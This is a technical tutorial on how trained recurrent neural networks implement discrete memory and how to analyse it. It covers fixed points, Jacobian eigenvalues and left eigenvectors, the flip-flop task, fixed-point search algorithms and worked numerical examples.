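# How trained recurrent networks implement discrete memory and how to read it from their weights

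## Recurrent networks, memory tasks and the mathematics needed

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each time step to the next. The network has no other record of earlier inputs, so if an output depends on an input from fifty steps ago, the hidden state has to keep information about that input for fifty steps. Engineers use these networks to process sequences, and neuroscientists use them to model neural circuits. In both fields, a training algorithm usually adjusts the weights until the outputs match the targets.

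Training specifies what the network should do but not how it does it. In *Opening the Black Box* (2013), Sussillo and Barak made this point and suggested treating the trained network as a dynamical system, a rule that moves a point through a space, here the space of hidden states. This approach requires a modest amount of calculus and linear algebra, most of which already appears in a network with a single unit.

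### The update and its continuous-time form

The plain recurrent network, or Elman network, computes its new hidden state from the old one and the current input:

h(t) = f(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b)

Here x(t) is the input at step t, W is the recurrent matrix, U holds the input weights and b is a vector of constant biases. With N hidden units, W is an N × N matrix whose entry in row i, column j is the weight from unit j to unit i. The function f acts on each unit separately. It is usually tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A linear readout, y(t) = V h(t) + c, turns the hidden state into an output.

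*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) starts from the more general form h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)), which also covers gated units. These units compute at every step how much of the old state to overwrite.

Neuroscience papers often let time run continuously. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, use an equation which, without its noise term and in the notation above, reads

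τ dh/dt = −h + tanh(W h + U x + b)

The time constant τ sets how quickly the units change, and the term −h makes every unit decay towards zero unless its inputs sustain it. A computer simulates this in small steps of length Δt. Each new state is the old state multiplied by 1 − Δt/τ, plus the tanh term multiplied by Δt/τ. Kurtkaya and colleagues set τ to 10 milliseconds and Δt to 5 milliseconds, so half of the old state carries over at each step. If Δt equals τ, nothing carries over directly and the update reduces to that of the plain network.

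### Discrete and continuous memory

Discrete memory is information with finitely many possible values that the hidden state keeps after the input that set it has gone. The hidden state consists of real numbers, so something else must make the memory discrete. One source of discreteness is the network's dynamics. *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) calls this information latching. A whole region of hidden states represents one stored value, and the dynamics pull the state back whenever noise pushes it slightly away. An input erases the value only if it pushes the state out of the region.

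A small push to a latched bit dies out, but a memory for a continuous quantity has no such protection. In one of the tasks that Sussillo and Barak studied, pulses of arbitrary height arrive at random times and the network must output the average of the last two. A perfect solution needs a plane of resting states, one for every pair of heights. The trained network, with 100 units, approximated this plane with a two-dimensional sheet of hidden states that moved only very slowly. Small random changes to its recurrent matrix then made the output drift. A push along the sheet moves the network to a state that represents another valid pair of heights, so the dynamics cannot correct it.

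### The tasks

The flip-flop task tests discrete memory and little else. Each input channel is silent apart from occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and each output must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own channel while ignoring the other channels. With three channels, the network must be able to hold 2³ = 8 combinations of signs. The task is old but still in use. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) uses a one-channel version that scores the output only after a delay following each pulse.

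In the repeat task, a network reads a list of symbols and must then reproduce it. Csordás and colleagues drew lists of up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30 and put a special marker after each list to start the repeat phase. That makes about 20 trillion possible lists, too many to examine the stored values one at a time. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann, 2023) defines a related family of tasks. The network reads s vectors whose entries are all −1 or 1, and then receives no further input. Every later output must be a fixed linear function of the s vectors before it. In the repeat copy version, that function returns the vector from s steps back, so the network has to reproduce its list over and over.

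In the running parity task, the network must report after every input whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The answer is a single bit, as in a one-channel flip-flop. But a flip-flop pulse overwrites the stored bit regardless of its value, whereas a 1 in the parity task must reverse it, and a mechanism that can overwrite a bit may be unable to reverse one.

The delayed cue task adds timing. In the version that Kurtkaya and colleagues used, one of two cues appears briefly, the outputs must stay at zero during a delay, and then the network must respond on the cue's channel. Some trials end with a period in which the outputs must return to zero. The network cannot solve this task by holding one constant state throughout the trial, because the readout must give different outputs during the delay and after it.

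*AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes a different kind of task. The network reads n real numbers, one per step, and has n outputs, one for each position. The largest output must be the one for the position of the second-largest number. The answer is discrete, but the network also has to keep some information about the sizes of the numbers so far, because the next number may change the ranking. These networks use ReLU, have no biases and start from a hidden state of zero.

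### Fixed points and the Jacobian

When the input is constant, the update is a map F from each hidden state to the next. A fixed point is a hidden state h* that the map leaves unchanged, so F(h*) = h*. In continuous time the condition is dh/dt = 0. For the two tanh equations above, both conditions reduce to h = tanh(W h + U x + b), so the discrete and continuous networks have the same fixed points, as *Learning fixed points of recurrent neural networks by reparameterizing the network model* (2023) points out for networks of this general form. A slow point is a hidden state that the update changes only slightly. On a task that lasts a few dozen steps, a slow point may work as well as a fixed point.

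In a large network, a computer has to search for these points. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives the discrete-time form of Sussillo and Barak's method, which minimises the squared distance between a state and its successor.

Whether a fixed point can store anything depends on what happens next to it. Take a single unit first and displace it by a small amount δ from h*. One step later the displacement is approximately F′(h*) δ, where F′ is the slope of the map. A slope of 0.5 halves the displacement at every step and a slope of 2 doubles it. With N units the slope becomes an N-by-N matrix, the Jacobian J. Its entry in row i and column j is the derivative of the next value of unit i with respect to the present value of unit j, taken at the chosen state. The displacement is now a vector, and

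δ(t+1) ≈ J δ(t)

Pollock (2020) warns in *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics* that this approximation holds only very close to the fixed point. Near an unstable fixed point, it predicts endless exponential growth, but the real state soon leaves the region and settles somewhere else.

J changes the direction of most displacements but only rescales those along a right eigenvector r, so that J r = λ r, where λ is the eigenvalue. After k steps, a displacement along r has been multiplied by λᵏ. In discrete time, a fixed point therefore attracts nearby states if every eigenvalue has modulus (absolute value) below 1. Complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs and make the state rotate around the fixed point, and their modulus determines whether the rotation shrinks or grows. *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes fixed points losing stability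 in this way during training. At first, each input symbol had one stable fixed point. As training continued, the modulus of the largest eigenvalue there rose above 1, the fixed point became unstable and lasting oscillations appeared around it.

In continuous time, a displacement along an eigenvector changes as e^(λt), so the fixed point attracts if every eigenvalue has a real part below 0. An eigenvalue λ of the plain network becomes (λ − 1)/τ in the continuous one, so the same weights can make a fixed point unstable in one and stable in the other. For example, a single tanh unit with a weight of −2 on itself has a fixed point at 0 with slope −2. In discrete time this point is unstable, and the unit ends up alternating between about 0.96 and −0.96. In continuous time with τ = 1, the eigenvalue is −3 and the unit settles at 0.

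An attractor is a stable fixed point or a larger set of states, such as a cycle, to which nearby states return. A saddle point attracts along most directions and repels along a few. Saddles store nothing themselves, but Sussillo and Barak explain that they matter for memory because a saddle with one unstable direction can gather states from a large volume and then send them to one of two attractors, depending on which side they leave.

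The modulus of an eigenvalue also gives a decay time. Setting |λ|ᵏ equal to e^(−k/T) and solving for T gives

T = −1 / ln|λ|

which is the number of steps in which a displacement shrinks to about 37% of its size. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives 1.4 steps, 0.9 gives 9.5 and 0.99 gives about 99.5. Close to 1, small changes in the eigenvalue make large differences to how long a trace lasts. (In continuous time the decay time is −1 divided by the real part.) *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) makes use of this at slow points, taking the largest eigenvalue modulus at the hundred slowest points from each memory period of a task.

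### Left eigenvectors

Right eigenvectors give the directions in which a trace persists, and left eigenvectors determine how strongly a given input excites each direction. A left eigenvector l satisfies lᵀJ = λlᵀ (the superscript T turns a column into a row). If J has a full set of eigenvectors, each left eigenvector l can be scaled so that its dot product with the matching right eigenvector r is 1, and its dot product with every other right eigenvector is then 0. The amount of a displacement δ that goes into direction r is therefore l · δ.

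This can differ a great deal from what the right eigenvector suggests. For example, let J have first row (0.9, 0.5) and second row (0, 0.2). The slow direction, with eigenvalue 0.9, is r = (1, 0), which lies entirely in unit 1. Its left eigenvector is l = (1, 0.714). A push to unit 2 alone, δ = (0, 1), has a lasting effect because l · δ = 0.714, even though δ is at right angles to r. After three steps the displacement is (0.515, 0.008). Unit 2 has almost returned to rest, while unit 1 is displaced by more than half the size of the original push, and that displacement fades by only about a tenth per step.

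### A memory with one unit

The smallest discrete memory is a single tanh unit that feeds back on itself with weight 2:

h(t) = tanh(2h(t−1) + u)

where u is the input as it reaches the unit. With u = 0 there are three fixed points, one at 0 and one at each of about ±0.9575. The slope of the map at a fixed point is 2(1 − h²), which is 2 at zero and about 0.166 at the outer two. So zero repels and the outer points attract. A unit that starts at 0.1 goes through 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854 and 0.936 on its way to 0.9575, and one that starts at −0.1 goes the same way with the signs reversed. The sign of h is one stored bit.

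Bengio and colleagues analysed this latch for any weight w above 1. They showed that an input below a critical size cannot change the sign of a unit at rest, however long it lasts. As an opposing input grows, the attractor shifts inwards, and at the critical size the slope there reaches 1 and the attractor disappears. For w = 2 this happens at h = ±0.707, which corresponds to an input of about 0.533. *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (Knorozova and Ronca, 2023) proves by a different method that a tanh unit with a weight above 1 works as a set, reset and hold device. Its formula gives the same limit, with ±0.533 as the widest range of inputs that hold the bit at weight 2.

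Passing the limit is necessary to flip the bit but may not be sufficient. Suppose the unit rests at −0.9575 and an input of 1 arrives. The first step takes it to −0.724 and the second to −0.419. If the input stops after either step, the unit returns to −0.9575. The third step takes it past zero to 0.160, and from there it goes on to 0.9575 without further input. A short pulse therefore has to be larger than a long one to write the same bit.

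| Self-weight w | Resting states | Slope at rest | Decay time in steps | Largest lasting input that leaves the bit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | ±0.710 | 0.619 | 2.1 | 0.078 |
| 2 | ±0.9575 | 0.166 | 0.56 | 0.533 |
| 3 | ±0.995 | 0.031 | 0.29 | 1.303 |

The short decay times measure how fast a disturbance to the unit's state dies out, and this fast decay is what protects the stored bit. It also makes training harder. Gradient descent relies on how a late output depends on an early state, and at w = 2 that dependence shrinks about sixfold with every step the unit is at rest, to roughly 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ after ten steps. Bengio and colleagues proved a general version of this trade-off and observed it in the latch. On sequences of 20 steps, training rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or the starting weight was small, and longer sequences made success even rarer.

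*A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) builds a memory cell from a continuous-time unit with tanh feedback, which has the same threshold at a gain of 1. The cell has one resting state below that gain and two above it.

This latch cannot compute running parity. Under a constant input, a unit with a positive self-weight moves in one direction until it settles, because its map is increasing. In the parity task, however, the stored bit must flip at every step of a run of 1s, however long the run. Knorozova and Ronca prove that stacking such units does not help as long as no unit feeds back to an earlier one. If the units can form loops with one another, networks of latches can implement any finite-state machine, including one that computes parity.

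A set of unconnected latches already has the arrangement of fixed points expected of a flip-flop network. Two units with weight 2 on themselves and no connection between them have 3 × 3 = 9 fixed points. The four corners, where both units are at ±0.9575, are attractors. Four more have one unit at zero, with eigenvalues 2 and 0.166, and are saddles, each between two corners that differ in one bit. The ninth, with both units at zero, repels in every direction. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) uses a grid of this shape as its reference for trained flip-flop networks. The networks that were reduced to the smallest size and retrained had all the corners, but only about 55% of the reference saddles for two bits and 41% for three. The task seems to constrain the attractors much more tightly than what lies between them.

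### The same weights in different states

The factor 1 − h² in the slope of the latch carries over to any tanh network. The derivative of tanh(a) is 1 − tanh²(a), and tanh(a) is just the new value of the unit, so the chain rule gives

J = diag(1 − h²) W

where h is the new hidden state and diag(1 − h²) is the matrix with those factors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At a fixed point the new and the old state are the same. Sussillo and Barak take as their state the values before the nonlinearity acts, so in their version the factors multiply the columns of the recurrent matrix where here they multiply the rows. The product has the same eigenvalues either way (their continuous-time Jacobian then subtracts 1 from each), but the eigenvectors differ, which is worth checking before comparing results from two papers.

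The formula scales each unit's incoming weights by a factor that depends on the unit's new value. At a value of 0.1 the factor is 0.99. At 0.98 it is about 0.04, so the unit hardly responds to the others even if its entries in W are large. In a ReLU network, the factor is 1 for an active unit and 0 for a silent one. J equals W in every state only if the network is linear. In a tanh network the two are equal at h = 0, a state that a flip-flop network usually leaves quickly.

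So the eigenvalues of W alone can give the wrong answer about memory. In the latch, W is the single number 2, and in a linear network with that weight any displacement would keep doubling forever. But W doesn't determine whether the latch has two resting states or how stable they are. Adding a constant bias of 1, which is above the limit of 0.533, removes the lower resting state, so the unit no longer stores anything even though W is still 2.

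## Finding the states in which a network rests

For the latch, finding the resting states means solving one equation with one unknown. A trained network with 1,000 units has 1,000 coupled equations, which usually have several solutions. W does not directly show how many solutions there are or where they are. Sussillo and Barak turned the problem into a minimisation, which standard software can carry out in many dimensions. Many later studies use their procedure or a variant of it.

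### Minimising the speed

Under a constant input, the speed of the network at h is the length of its next step, |F(h) − h|. Let q be half the square of that:

q(h) = ½ |F(h) − h|²

In continuous time, dh/dt replaces F(h) − h. Either way, q is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else.

1. Hold the input constant. For a flip-flop network the natural value is zero, because the network has to remember between pulses.
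2. Run the network on ordinary trials, record the hidden states it passes through and pick some hundreds of them at random as starting states.
3. From each starting state, change h (not the weights) so as to reduce q, until q stops falling. The gradient is (J − I)ᵀ(F(h) − h), where I is the identity matrix.
4. Keep the end points with q close to zero as fixed points. Set aside those with a small but clearly positive q as possible slow points, and drop the rest.
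5. Merge end points that lie within a small distance of each other.
6. Use the eigenvalues of the Jacobian to classify each remaining point as an attractor, a saddle or a repeller (unstable in every direction).

*FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) presents a TensorFlow toolbox that computes gradients and Jacobians by automatic differentiation, so users don't have to derive them by hand for each architecture. It therefore also handles gated networks. Golub and Sussillo tested the toolbox on a 16-unit LSTM, a widely used gated network, trained on the 3-bit flip-flop task, and found eight stable fixed points and a number of saddles.

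Reducing q can lead to a different fixed point than running the network does. If the latch starts at 0.3 with no input, the unit climbs to 0.9575. Gradient descent on q from the same state, with a step size of 1, goes through 0.200, 0.072 and 0.004 towards the unstable fixed point at zero. The boundary between these two outcomes is 0.441, where the unit moves fastest. Descent in small steps from any state between 0.441 and 1 ends at 0.9575.

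Minimizing q finds saddles because q depends only on how fast the state moves, not its direction, so every fixed point is a minimum of q. Simulation does not find them. It reaches a saddle only if the state has no displacement along the unstable directions, and any rounding error there grows. Running the dynamics backwards finds repellers by turning them into attractors, but it misses saddles, which still have unstable directions when time is reversed.

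### Slow points and useless minima

The optimiser can also stop where q is above zero. For the gradient to vanish there, J must have an eigenvalue of exactly 1, with the velocity F(h) − h as a left eigenvector. (J could also equal I outright, which is rare in a large network.)

The latch provides examples of both a useful and a useless minimum of q. When it rests at 0.9575 and then receives a lasting input of −0.55, just past the limit of 0.533, the upper attractor disappears. But q still has a minimum of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ at 0.716, where the unit moves by only 0.0086 per step. The unit needs about 25 steps to get past zero, so the bit survives if the task never presents such an input for more than ten steps. Sussillo and Barak use the word ghost for a minimum like this, which remains after a fixed point disappears. With an input of −1, q also has a minimum, at 0.941, but the unit moves by 0.234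 per step there and the bit flips within three steps, so this minimum does not help explain memory.

In a larger network, the Jacobian at a slow point still describes the directions in which the state moves faster than a drift. A two-dimensional continuous-time example in Sussillo and Barak's paper has a ghost with eigenvalues −2 and 0. Trajectories collapse quickly into a single channel and then creep along it. The paper's condition for trusting the Jacobian at such a point is that, for some range of displacements, the linear term must exceed both the velocity at the point and the curvature that the approximation ignores. If the velocity is too high, any displacement large enough for the linear term to exceed it is also large enough for the curvature to matter.

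### The 3-bit flip-flop network

Sussillo and Barak's main test for discrete memory was a tanh network with 1,000 units that held three bits. They trained it with the FORCE algorithm, which here adjusted only the readout weights. This still changed the network's dynamics because the outputs fed back into it. They then drove the network through all 24 one-bit transitions (eight memories, three bits to flip in each), picked 600 states from these trajectories and minimised q starting from each, with the input at zero.

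The 600 searches ended at 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Two had four unstable directions, and trajectories leaving them seemed to connect three memories, though these connections had no obvious use. The other 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and trajectories that started just off them ran to the attractors on either side.

Three uncoupled latches would have a similar number of fixed points, 27, but a different mix: eight attractors, 12 saddles with one unstable direction, six with two, and a repeller with three. Nobody had designed the trained network to have saddles between its memories, and some pairs of attractors had more than one saddle between them. The eight attractors have been more repeatable than the saddles. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports eight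 stable points on the same task, with saddles that have one, two or three unstable directions. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) also found the eight points in 64-unit tanh networks, but they could change the weights to remove these points while the network still did the task.

A saddle can lie between two attractors without the network using it, so Sussillo and Barak tested one transition, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), by raising the size of the input pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer and closer to the saddle before falling back to the old memory. Once the pulse exceeded a certain size, the trajectory went to the new memory instead.

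The latch has the same threshold in one dimension. A one-step pulse takes the unit from −0.9575 to tanh(−1.915 + u). At u = 1.90 the unit lands at −0.015 and slowly returns to −0.9575, and at u = 1.93 it lands at 0.015 and continues to 0.9575. The unstable point at zero separates the two outcomes. With many units, the boundary is a surface of states that converge to the saddle, and a pulse flips the bit if it carries the state across that surface.

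### Which input, which starting states, what tolerance

A network's fixed points depend on its input. The latch has three at zero input but only one at 0.6, so a search with the pulse switched on would wrongly suggest that it has no memory. Sussillo and Barak also trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, each set by a constant input. They had to include that input in q, and the fixed points they found did not exist without it. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) likewise holds the input at the value of interest, and it starts the search from the last state of a noise-free trial. For networks with internal noise, it repeats the search accounting for the noise, because noise shifts the fixed points.

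If the input changes at every step, the fixed point moves too. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) measures this in the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that classifies an image over a series of internal steps. The hidden state was on average 41.4 away from the current step's fixed point, but only 5.9 away from the previous step's. The fixed points still explain the motion in that network if one accounts for this one-step lag.

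The choice of starting states limits what the search can find. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) starts six searches for each rhythm its network produces, one from the average state and five from slightly perturbed copies of it. That may be enough to locate a fixed point near an oscillation, but on a flip-flop network, six starts so close together would miss most of the memories.

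The tolerance on q is easier to judge as a speed. Sussillo and Barak set it to 10⁻³⁰ for the flip-flop, which corresponds to a speed of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, about as small as double-precision arithmetic can resolve. The default in rnntoolkit, a package for PyTorch, is 10⁻¹², or 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per step. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching* accepts a squared speed below 10⁻¹⁰, or 10⁻⁵ per step. If the speed stays the same, the state drifts by at most about 0.01 over 1,000 steps. For a memory task, the drift over a trial should be compared with the distance between memories.

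A low speed does not guarantee that the end point is close to a fixed point. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the remaining distance is roughly the speed divided by |1 − λ|. With a speed of 10⁻⁵ and an eigenvalue of 0.999, it is 0.01. Two searches that approach the same fixed point from opposite sides can then stop 0.02 apart, and rnntoolkit, which by default merges points within 0.001 of each other, would count them as two. A larger merging distance risks combining distinct fixed points, since an attractor and a saddle can lie very close together just before they annihilate each other.

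### Detecting missing points

A gradient search cannot prove that it has found every fixed point, however many starts it uses, but for tanh networks a simple count can sometimes show that some are missing. The update of a tanh network maps a bounded region into itself. The Lefschetz fixed-point theorem then implies that fixed points with an even number of real Jacobian eigenvalues above 1 must outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one, provided no eigenvalue equals 1. For example, two uncoupled latches have five fixed points with an even number (four attractors and one repeller) and four with an odd number (all saddles).

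In continuous time, the number of unstable directions serves the same purpose. Sussillo and Barak's list has ten points with an even number (eight attractors and two points with four unstable directions) and 16 with an odd number. The difference is −6 instead of 1, so the network must have at least seven more fixed points than the 26 they listed. This doesn't affect their account of the transitions, because they looked only near states that the network visits.

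A missing saddle between two known attractors is easier to find. Dabholkar and Barak (2025) use a binary search in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*. They simulate the network from a point on the line between the attractors, see where it ends up, and halve the interval around the place where the outcome changes. Twenty halvings locate the boundary to about a millionth of the distance between the attractors. A simulation from a state that close to the boundary usually lingers near a saddle, so the state is a good starting point for minimising q.

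### Exact search in ReLU networks

ReLU networks allow a search without gradients, because they are linear as long as no unit switches on or off. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, work with networks of the form

h(t) = A h(t−1) + W max(0, h(t−1)) + b

where A is diagonal. Choose a pattern of positive ("on") and negative ("off") units and write it as a diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros. The only candidate for a fixed point with that pattern is (I − A − W D)⁻¹ b, if the inverse exists. If the signs of the solution match the pattern, the fixed point is real. If not, it is virtual and the network has no fixed point there.

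Suppose two units each keep half their value, receive a constant 1 and inhibit each other, so that h₁ becomes 0.5h₁ − max(0, h₂) + 1 and h₂ does the same with the roles swapped. There are four patterns to try:

| Assumed pattern | Solution | Signs match? | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, off | (2, −2) | yes | 0.5, 0.5 (attractor) |
| off, on | (−2, 2) | yes | 0.5, 0.5 (attractor) |
| on, on | (0.667, 0.667) | yes | 1.5, −0.5 (saddle) |
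| off, off | (2, 2) | no | none (virtual) |

The network stores one bit, and solving four small linear systems was enough to find all its fixed points. A network with N units, however, has 2ᴺ patterns to try. If a 20-unit network has a single fixed point, trying patterns in random order takes about 524,000 attempts on average.

Eisenmann and colleagues' algorithm, SCYFI, starts from a random pattern and solves for the candidate. If the candidate's signs don't match the pattern, it takes those signs as the next pattern and solves again. In the example, "off, off" gives (2, 2), whose signs are "on, on", and solving with that pattern gives the saddle. After a set number of failures, the algorithm restarts from a new random pattern. To find cycles of k states, it solves for k patterns at once.

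In tests on networks with one known fixed point, the number of patterns that SCYFI visited typically grew polynomially with the number of units, or more slowly. SCYFI provably needs at most linear time under conditions that make the norms of A and W add up to less than 1. But every step then brings any two states closer together, so the network has only one fixed point and cannot hold a bit in separate attractors. For networks that hold discrete memories, the evidence for SCYFI's speed is empirical.

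*Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) gives a method guaranteed to find every resting state in a narrower class of networks, those with low-rank recurrent matrices. If the recurrent matrix of a network with N units has rank R, it is the product of an N × R and an R × N matrix, so without input the search can stay within an R-dimensional space. Each unit's threshold divides this space along a flat surface, and N such divisions produce far fewer than 2ᴺ regions. With 100 ReLU units and rank 2, there are at most 5,051 regions, each requiring the solution of two equations, compared with about 10³⁰ regions without the rank restriction.

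| Method | Networks | Work | Certain to find all fixed points? | Finds slow points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising q | any with usable derivatives | one minimisation per starting state | no | yes |
| Every on/off pattern | ReLU | 2ᴺ linear systems | yes | no |
| SCYFI | ReLU | usually far fewer systems | only with unlimited restarts | no |
| Low-rank enumeration | ReLU, rank R | of order Nᴿ systems | yes | no |

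The last column matters for trained networks because an exact search misses memories that drift slowly enough to outlast the trial. So q is still worth checking when a ReLU network seems to have too few fixed points.

### The boundaries between memories

The fixed points alone are not enough to determine how large a push a memory can withstand, or in which direction it is weakest. Dabholkar and Barak train a second network to compute a function ψ of the hidden state that grows exponentially along every trajectory and is zero on the boundary between two memories. They tested this on a 64-unit network trained on a one-bit flip-flop task. They drew random curves between the two attractors and simulated the network from 100 points on each curve to find where it crossed the boundary. The zeros of ψ lay close to the true crossings. Using ψ, they also found a push that flipped the bit and was smaller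 than the push needed straight towards the other attractor. The method needs care because a function that is zero throughout one memory's region also satisfies the equation for ψ. Dabholkar and Barak also have no bound on the error.

*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) builds the boundary between basins of attraction piece by piece in ReLU networks. Near a saddle, the boundary is flat and spanned by the saddle's stable eigenvectors. The algorithm runs sample points from this piece backwards in time into neighbouring linear regions and fits a new piece in each. In a 15-unit network trained to choose between two options, the two attractors lay 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary, so neither choice was much easier to overturn than the other. The method assumes that each state has only one predecessor, and it misses the boundary of any saddle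 not found in the preceding search.

### Attractors as a directed graph

The nearest point of the boundary may lie in a direction in which no input pushes the state. In *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (2018), Ceni, Ashwin and Livi measure the distance only along directions that the inputs use. An excitable connection leads from one attractor to another if a push of limited size can carry the state from the first to the second. Ceni et al. extract the directed graph of attractors and excitable connections from a trained network in four steps.

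1. Find the stable fixed points by minimising q, and make each one a node.
2. For each node, collect the changes in hidden state that input pulses cause when the network is near it, and use principal component analysis to find the few directions that account for most of these changes.
3. Lay a grid of states around the node in those directions and run the network without input from each, noting where it settles.
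4. Draw an arrow to every other attractor that some grid state reaches. Label it with the distance to the nearest such state, which estimates the smallest push that triggers the transition.

This was first tried on two small networks built by hand for the 2-bit flip-flop task, one with two units and one with four. The four-unit network has 25 fixed points: four attractors, eight saddles with one unstable direction, eight with two, four with three, and one repeller. Only the attractors and the saddles with one unstable direction take part in the task. The threshold was about 0.83 for the arrows that flip one bit and about 1.19 for those that flip both, which the task never requires.

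In networks with 500 units, three directions were enough to describe the effect of the pulses. One of these networks did the task well apart from occasional small errors, and its graph had two extra attractors. During one error, the network had moved to one of them, where the output was (−0.84, −0.40) instead of the target (−1, −1). From there the easiest transitions led back to correct memories, so the error did not last.

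The graph may also indicate how well a network tolerates noise. Ceni and colleagues compared two networks with almost the same error on the task. One had two unwanted arrows, and its required transitions were not equally easy to trigger, by a measure that combines each threshold with the share of grid states that lead to the target. It failed once the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.08. The other had no unwanted arrows and worked until the noise reached 0.14. Two networks are too few to establish a rule. The grid also requires many simulations if the inputs push in many directions. With 12 points along each of three axes, it already takes 1,728 simulations per attractor, and each further axis multiplies that number by 12.

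## Reading the Jacobian: what is kept and what an input writes

To explain how an input changes a network's memory, we need more than the locations of its fixed points. Near a fixed point the update is almost linear, so we can calculate how much of an input goes into each direction, how quickly that part fades and how it affects the output.

### The expansion with inputs

Let h* be a fixed point under a constant input x*, usually zero, and let δ be the displacement of the hidden state from h*. Keeping only the linear terms of the update gives

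δ(t) ≈ J δ(t−1) + G (x(t) − x*)

The input Jacobian G holds the derivative of each unit's next value with respect to each input. In a tanh network, G = diag(1 − h*²) U, so a unit whose value is close to ±1 responds weakly to inputs as well as to other units. When x* = 0, an input x displaces the state by G x in one step. This displacement is often called the effective input.

In this approximation, the effects of successive inputs simply add up. The part of an input that remains k steps later is Jᵏ G x, or, written out in eigenvectors,

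Jᵏ G x = Σₐ λₐᵏ rₐ (lₐ · G x)

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams et al., 2019) used this formula to analyse networks that classify reviews. Here lₐ · G x is the amount the input writes into direction a, and λₐᵏ is the fraction left after k steps. Multiplying rₐ by the readout matrix V gives the direction's effect on the output. An input can write strongly into a direction that fades at once or has no effect on the output.

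1. Choose a fixed or slow point close to the states of interest, and compute J and G there by automatic differentiation.
2. Find the eigenvalues and right eigenvectors of J. Keep the directions whose decay times are long compared with the delay in the task.
3. Invert the matrix whose columns are the right eigenvectors. The rows of the inverse are the left eigenvectors, already scaled so that l · r = 1.
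4. Compute l · G x for every kept direction and every input that occurs in the task.
5. Compute V r to see which of these directions reach the output.
6. Give the full network the same inputs and compare its response with the prediction.

Software that returns left eigenvectors directly often scales them to length 1, which makes the amounts in step 4 wrong. If two right eigenvectors are almost parallel, the inversion becomes unreliable, and computing Jᵏ G x directly is safer.

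### An input at right angles to the memory

Let J have first row (1, 5) and second row (0, 0.5). Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. The right eigenvector for 1 is (1, 0), so information stays along this direction. The matching left eigenvector is (1, 10), because multiplying it by J from the right gives (1, 5 + 5) = (1, 10). For the eigenvalue 0.5, the right eigenvector is (−10, 1) and the left eigenvector is (0, 1).

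An effective input of (0, 1) has no component along the memory direction, but its dot product with (1, 10) is 10, so the state approaches (10, 0). It goes from (0, 1) to (5, 0.5), (7.5, 0.25), (8.75, 0.125) and so on. The second unit loses half its value at each step while driving the first, which keeps everything it receives.

| Effective input | Angle to the memory axis | Amount written | After one step | After three steps | In the end |
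|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0° | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 90° | 10 | (5, 0.5) | (8.75, 0.125) | (10, 0) |
| (−10, 1) | 5.7° | 0 | (−5, 0.5) | (−1.25, 0.125) | (0, 0) |

Judging by the right eigenvector alone, one would expect the network to ignore the second input and remember the third. The opposite is true.

### Non-normal matrices

The right and left eigenvectors can differ because J is non-normal, meaning that JJᵀ ≠ JᵀJ. The eigenvectors of a normal matrix can be chosen at right angles, and the left and right eigenvectors then coincide (up to complex conjugation). In the example, the two right eigenvectors are only 5.7° apart. *Non-normal Dynamics on Non-reciprocal Networks* (2025) measures non-normality by this angle. The smaller the angle, the larger the temporary effects that the eigenvalues do not predict.

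Non-normality also makes eigenvalues sensitive to small errors. If the lower-left entry of J changes from 0 to −0.01, the eigenvalue of 1 drops to 0.862, so a memory that would have lasted forever has a decay time of 6.7 steps. In a normal matrix, the same change could move an eigenvalue by at most 0.01.

The largest singular value of J, here 5.12, is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector in one step. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) finds this value and the direction J stretches most by repeatedly multiplying a vector by J and then by its transpose, without building J. This helps with models like the Continuous Thought Machine, whose 4,096 units would give J almost 17 million entries. At that model's fixed points, *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* reports a median of 0.15 for the largest eigenvalue modulus and 3.2 for the largest singular value. The singular value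 was typically about 23 times the eigenvalue modulus after training, compared with about 7 times when the recurrent part was untrained but received the same image features. It is still unclear what the network gains from this amplification.

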